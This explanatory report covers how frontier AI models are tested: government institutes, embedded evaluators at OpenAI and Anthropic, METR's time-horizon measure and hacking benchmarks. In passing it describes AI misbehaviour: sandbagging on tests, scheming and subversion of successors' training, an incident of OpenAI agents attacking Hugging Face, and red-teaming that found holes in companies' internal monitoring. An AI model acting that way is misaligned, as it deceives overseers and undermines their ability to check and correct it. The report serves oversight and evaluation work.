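CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name fits a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

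AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarises in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some of the people AP interviewed worry that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the center could gain prominence and money from being closer to the president.

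CAISSI takes part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But the White House hasn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Recent results aren't public either, so outsiders have little way to know what the center tests or what it finds.

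### Developers and other outside groups

Developers also test their own models, and they can run experiments that outsiders can't. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately trained its open-weight gpt-oss models for harm to learn how dangerous someone else could make them. It did the training itself because few groups outside the large developers have the infrastructure, and it asked outside assessors to review the method. Their comments changed the final procedure, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and OpenAI recorded its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. Such a review can catch a flawed method, but the assessors still have to trust the company's account of what it ran.

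Several smaller groups specialise in one kind of risk. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests hacking ability and has published an assessment of GPT-5 (a later section covers its misconfigured tests). Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. In its reply to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that both groups tested its o3 model, as did METR and the British and American institutes. They received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. This access lets testers check whether a finding about an early version still holds for a later one, which partly addresses ARC's complaint about GPT-4.

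Epoch AI, a research group, runs benchmarks on many developers' models and publishes the scores, which makes it easier to compare models and follow trends. The International Network of government institutes develops shared methods through work such as the multilingual exercise on AI judges in the previous section. Unlike the other organizations, including the British institute and the American center, the EU AI Office has legal powers over developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can act through this office to request access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

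### What the o1 report contained

The joint British and American report on o1 is an example of a government evaluation published in detail. It covers biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each country's institute ran its own tests. For each domain, the report describes the tasks, the agent, the scoring rule and the results, and suggests future work. For biology, the US institute also compared results with and without tools.

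US AISI and UK AISI gave the same tasks to o1 and to older models, several of which had been public for months. The comparison helps show what a new release would add. A high score is less alarming if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. On Cybench, the best older model solved 35% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, against o1's 45%. On the UK institute's challenges, the best older model solved 90% at the "technical non-expert" level, against o1's 79%, and both solved 46% at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level. These results don't show a clear jump in hacking ability, though the institutes thought a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher.

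The institutes tested a version of the model without the full set of safeguards planned for the public, so the results measure what the model could do, not how much of that an ordinary user could get it to do. The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and said readers shouldn't take them as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. They shared their first findings with OpenAI before the launch, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

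### Kinds of access

The o1 testers had early access to a model with fewer safeguards. Today's testers may get less than that or a good deal more:

| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What users can get the released product to do | Abilities hidden by refusals; problems before release |
| Model with fewer safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How it behaves in the company's own work |
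| Raw reasoning text | Signs of deception or deliberate underperformance | Motives that the model doesn't write down |
| Internal documents and incident records | What happened in training and real use, and how staff responded | Events that nobody recorded or handed over |
| Staff placed inside the company | How training, monitoring and internal use fit together | Whatever the terms of the placement exclude |

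A model without safeguards is often a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. For GPT-5, OpenAI let organisations in cybersecurity and biosafety test models with and without safeguards. If only the version without safeguards completes a dangerous task, the safeguards seem to be working, but if neither version completes it, testers learn little about them.

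Several other groups could read GPT-5's reasoning text, or chain of thought. This can help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has noticed it is being tested. Scores alone don't distinguish a sandbagging model from a weak one.

Internal records can show things that testing the model can't, such as whether the company noticed a problem and what it did next. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic chose what to share, but METR tried to mark for readers which conclusions depended on evidence that outsiders couldn't check.

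Closer access has often come with less freedom to publish. A researcher who uses only the public interface doesn't need the developer's approval to publish. But contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. Another excerpt exempts results from generally available versions. A tester under these terms may know about a problem before release, when a warning would be most useful, but need the developer's permission to describe it.

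### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a thorough test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could interfere with its successor's training during that time. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where the problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model.

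In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The accord is voluntary and didn't settle who should pay the evaluators or how much access they should have.

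Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

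METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The evaluators with the most access therefore also have the most freedom to publish, unlike under OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

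OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. The arrangements differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls: whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
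- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run and the agreed limits on access, it sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring systems.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
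- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that it will publish findings too.

### The dispute over independence

Critics immediately said that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent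 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI itself says that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak with employees outside the approved group. OpenAI also has a process for giving assessors formal statements about things they learn informally.

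These statements matter because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

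The right to describe a redaction is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing, but it doesn't help with problems the evaluators never hear about. If the only employee who noticed a fault isn't on the approved list and doesn't come forward, the published report will contain no redaction and no refused statement. So I think the limits on whom evaluators may talk to are more serious than the limits on what they may print.

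Employees may also be reluctant to speak with outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak with third parties. If so, evaluators who rely on interviews would learn less.

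Money is another source of disagreement. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free computing credits or both. Some decline, and OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. But even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, because it may hope for access to the next model, and AP notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

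Accenture has a more direct interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still want to protect a profitable partnership.

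Short visits limit how much material even a fully independent team can check for itself. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

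Evaluators argue that such terms are worth accepting because the access gives them evidence nobody else has. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a team from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking parts of OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which no one could have found through a public interface. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and it plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

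This argument is strongest when the evaluators find something wrong. A vulnerability in a monitoring system is real even if the company chose the testers, paid them and restricted their interviews. A finding of no serious problem depends much more on the terms of the evaluation, because readers need to know which records, employees and training runs the evaluators couldn't access.

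## Tasks timed against skilled people

METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model has a predicted success rate of 50% or some other chosen level. To calculate it, METR needs a model it can run, a set of tasks, and the time skilled people take to do them, but not access to the developer's staff or internal records.

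*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because most benchmarks cover only a narrow range of difficulty. A test that suits one generation of models is soon too easy, and its scores can't be compared with those on the harder test that replaces it. Human working time gives a common scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours, or about 5,400 times as long.

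### The tasks

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three sets. The largest, HCAST, contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take skilled people from one minute to about 30 hours. Its designers wanted realistic tasks that a professional with a few years' experience could usually solve, rather than the hardest tasks possible. RE-Bench added seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

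METR wrote the other 66 tasks, called software atomic actions, for this study. Each takes a person between one and 30 seconds. For example, one is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute, so very short tasks are needed to place them on the scale. To avoid favouring any model, METR wrote these tasks before looking at any AI attempts.

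The examples below come from Kwa and colleagues, except the last, which Lee describes.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
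| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |
| About 30 hours | Fix a robot's control software so that it follows curves quickly despite slipping wheels |

### The people and their times

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than the others. Across all three sets, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

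The researchers kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, discarding those that failed or had other problems, such as the use of a forbidden AI tool. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. 21 HCAST tasks had no successful timed attempt, so METR staff estimated their lengths from informal test runs and from similar tasks.

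Failed attempts aren't counted, so a two-hour task is one that took about two hours for the people who finished it. Not every professional would finish it in that time. If slower workers were more likely to give up, the recorded times are shorter than a typical professional would need.

The other two sets needed different methods. People attempting RE-Bench tried to score as high as they could rather than finish quickly, so every task counts as eight hours. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours. METR employees did the very short tasks in a web app that timed them until they chose a response.

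### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every attempt as a pass or a fail. They then fitted a logistic curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are estimated from the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by β.

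METR's method adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from people's answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long each task takes people. This works well on average. The models' mean success rate on a task had a correlation of −0.91 with the logarithm of human time. But even after allowing for length, different models tended to fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40, so some tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest.

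Suppose that an agent has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. For an 80% success rate, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 2 to the power (ln 4/β). The power is about 2.31, so the answer is about 12 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
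| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

(METR's published code and posts may use a different base for the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the slope of this same curve would be 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87.)

The gap can be much larger for a real model. On the original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a factor of nearly 11, against five in the invented case, and it implies a slope of about 0.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had horizons of 59 and about 15 minutes, a factor of four. Opus 4.5 could do some very long tasks, but it was hardly more dependable than older models on tasks of half an hour. (A mistake in the fitting, which METR corrected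 later, exaggerated such gaps somewhat.)

The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. In a family of 16, each task has a quarter of the weight of a task with no relatives. To get an interval, METR draws a new sample of task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve again to this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval therefore includes the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the set.

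### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take skilled people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

Completing many short tasks does not give an agent a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

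The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With many attempts at each task, it could be expected to finish about two thirds of them, whereas a model with a 50% chance on every task would finish nearly all.

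An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's day of work or any given share of a job. The people in the study were new to each task, and an experienced employee would get much more done in eight hours. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

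### From one hour to a working week

The 2025 paper covered 13 models released from 2019 onwards, whose horizons grew close to exponentially with release date. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Among models from 2024 alone, the horizon appeared to double about every three months, but there were too few of them to support a forecast.

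Some of the growth came from better recovery after mistakes. The researchers sorted 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1 by cause. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it repeated an action that wasn't working, and o1 failed that way twice. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

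In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, the UK institute's software, though this had little effect on the results. The new estimates, in minutes with 95% intervals, mostly stayed within the old intervals:

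| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimates for old models mostly fell and those for new models rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Since the models hadn't changed, the choice of tasks alone can change the doubling time by 20 days.

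The next revision corrected a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so nearly all the evidence about it lies on the upper part of the curve, and a flatter curve through the same points doesn't drop to 50% until the tasks are longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. After the correction, the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

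By then the leading models were outgrowing the tasks. None took longer than about 30 hours, and a curve can't be pinned down at its lower end without tasks that the model fails. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a reading of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. (A June reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was unstable too, and the transcripts of its runs come up later.)

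On 20 November 2026 METR published results on a harder set of tasks, known as TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Models still fell short on tasks that required judgment, a result relevant to tests of AI research.

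*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the work week is 40 hours, that is more than three times the March figure for Opus 4.6. But the work-week figure is a rounded number from a press summary, and it can't be compared properly with the earlier readings without its success rate and interval. Part of the rise may also reflect the new tasks, as it did in January.

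A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, estimated the same rate for recent progress, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing power. The November figure does not show this slowdown yet.

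In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length around the middle of 2027. The 2027 date is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem, because the starting point is rough and the growth rate has shifted with each new set of tasks.

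### Too few long tasks, with uncertain times

Shashwat Goel pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so passing one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. The tasks METR added lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But intervals were soon wide again for stronger models, and the one for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

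The human times for the long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five, and the rest relied on estimates. To gauge the errors, METR compared repeated timings of the same task, and compared estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. These errors inflate the longest recorded times, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its length was overestimated.

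METR also recalculated its results under different assumptions. The effects are largest for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the edge of the task set:

| Change to the calculation | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
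| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Try to remove the noise in human times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The change in the first row improves the model's record but, oddly, lowers its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so an occasional failure there counts heavily in the fit. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as one on a task with a 50% chance. These failures flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

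Most of these changes lower the latest estimates, so the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is more likely too high than too low. METR notes that reasonable choices generally give estimates within the published intervals, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single horizon. If a set happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor and the doubling time hardly changes. This argument supports the long-run trend well, but it is weaker for the newest models. The fitting mistake, for example, lengthened strong models' horizons and tended to shorten those of weak models, which made growth look faster.

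Bad time estimates can also distort a trend. When the researchers applied their method to the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, they used annotators' guesses of how long each issue would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. The researchers attributed the faster doubling to the guesses, which were too low for the easiest issues and so made the weaker models look worse than they were.

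The obvious remedy is to time people on longer tasks, but this is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since some would have to leave their jobs. Several people would need to finish the same task before METR could average their times.

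### Who counts as a skilled person

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The horizon does depend heavily on who is timed. In a small test on real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

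If that ratio held generally, the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would take, and recommends treating them as the times a new hire or freelance contractor would need. That comparison is reasonable for a company choosing between an AI agent and a contractor for a self-contained job, but it is a poor way to judge whether the agent could replace an employee who knows the project.

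The choice of people matters less for the trend. If maintainers' times were used, an 18-fold difference would delay the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four doublings, or 15 months at the latest reported pace. The doubling time would change only if the ratio between the two groups' times differed between short and long tasks, and METR's test was too small to show whether it does.

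### Clean tasks with automatic scores

Real work is often vaguer than METR's tasks. Witkin quotes differences that METR itself listed: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many knowledge workers.

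Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how a task's "messiness" affects agents' success. They checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or real-time coordination, and gave one point for each. For HCAST tasks of a given length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks. On tasks under an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups over the period studied.

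This is evidence against the idea that models were improving only on tidy tasks. It doesn't extend far, though, because even METR's messy tasks were fairly clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The relation between messiness and success could be quite different in that range.

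METR also reports, from later work, that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that the growth rate is misleading too, because success on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October, far from a 50% horizon of a working week (these records are covered in the section on real work). OpenAI's tasks and method of judging success differ from METR's, so the comparison can't show that METR's figure is wrong for METR's tasks, but it makes that figure hard to treat as a forecast of what agents will do in an office.

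### The 50% bar

Critics have asked why METR doesn't set a higher bar than 50%, since a worker who failed at half of their assignments wouldn't keep the job for long. METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The invented agent, with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, has a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds. To measure that, METR would have to test the agent on hundreds of trivial questions, which is a poor way to learn about long projects.

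METR also expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar so far. That helps with forecasting growth, but users still need to know how long the horizon is at the success rate their work requires. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can check each result and try again. If errors are hard to notice, even the 80% horizon may overstate the length of tasks an agent can be trusted with.

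### Training on similar tasks

Goel's other objection is that developers train their models on the same kinds of work that METR tests. Most tasks in the range he examined were capture-the-flag challenges or machine-learning problems, and OpenAI has said that it targets these abilities in its Codex models. A developer could raise its models' time horizon by buying more training examples of this kind from a data company. Goel thinks developers have reasons to train on such tasks other than improving their place on the chart. Because they train on them, he thinks the results are unlikely to generalise to other work.

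METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because this removed all the RE-Bench tasks in use, on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems that involve optimising a program or a model, so METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

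Keeping tasks private doesn't address Goel's concern, however, because a model can practice on similar problems without ever seeing METR's. Training on many hacking challenges may actually make a model better at hacking. Its horizon would then be accurate for hacking but still overstate what it can do in fields where developers have less training data or no automatic way to check an answer. METR has found exponential growth in other domains too, but with very different horizons, so a figure measured mostly on software can't be applied to them.

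## Tests of hacking

Hacking can be scored automatically because an attack either reaches its target or doesn't. Testers use standalone puzzles, flaws in real software, and whole simulated networks. The more closely a test resembles a real attack, the more the agent has to find out for itself, and the more work the test takes to build.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent gets a short description and either some files or the address of a running program, and succeeds by submitting the flag. Cybench, the public set from 2024 that US AISI used to test o1, takes its challenges from four professional-level competitions. The categories are cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), exploiting compiled programs, and miscellaneous. US AISI and UK AISI report that the agent worked in Kali Linux, an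 operating system that comes with security software, and could use a tool that turns compiled programs back into readable code.

Cybench's first-solve times put every challenge on one scale, but they measure the speed of the fastest team in a professional contest. The British institute's expert ratings are easier to relate to a real attacker, but they depend on the experts' judgment. Cybench mostly tests finding and exploiting weaknesses, while the British tests of o1 also covered network operations, operating systems, and planning and executing an attack.

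Outsiders can't make the same comparison for recent models, because the American center has stopped publishing its reports. The o1 report is therefore mainly useful as a record of how the two designs differed in 2024.

Scores on such puzzles rose quickly. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and did about as well on them as the 403 human teams, but the human teams did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. These figures come from Hack The Box itself, and Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reported them when Hack The Box launched a related product.

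The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar rise in its tests. In December 2025 it reported that models succeeded at about half of its apprentice-level tasks, compared with under 10% two years earlier. That year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's experts assign this level to tasks that need up to ten years of experience.

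Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 73% of the expert-level challenges by April 2026. A later comparison, relayed by gentic.news, put Mythos Preview at 68.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 at 52.4%. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by about four points, more than the roughly three points between it and GPT-5.5 in the later comparison, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two models is better.

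The main weakness of this design is that it guarantees a solution exists somewhere in the small set of files provided. An attacker facing a company's network has no such guarantee and may spend days on a system with no usable flaw.

### Flaws in real software

Some tests use software that people run in practice. In the easier version, the agent gets a program with a previously reported flaw and has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. The tester can run the exploit to check whether it works.

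OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% to 39.0% has at least two possible explanations: the model may have read about the older flaws during training, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. These can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Using recent flaws makes it less likely that a model has already read about them, but only until they appear in the next model's training data.

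In the harder version, the agent has to find a flaw that nobody has reported, called a zero-day because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. The contractor Booz Allen gives the agent compiled programs without their source code. In its easy test, the agent searches a small part of the code for planted flaws. In its difficult test, the agent has to find new flaws in a large part of the code.

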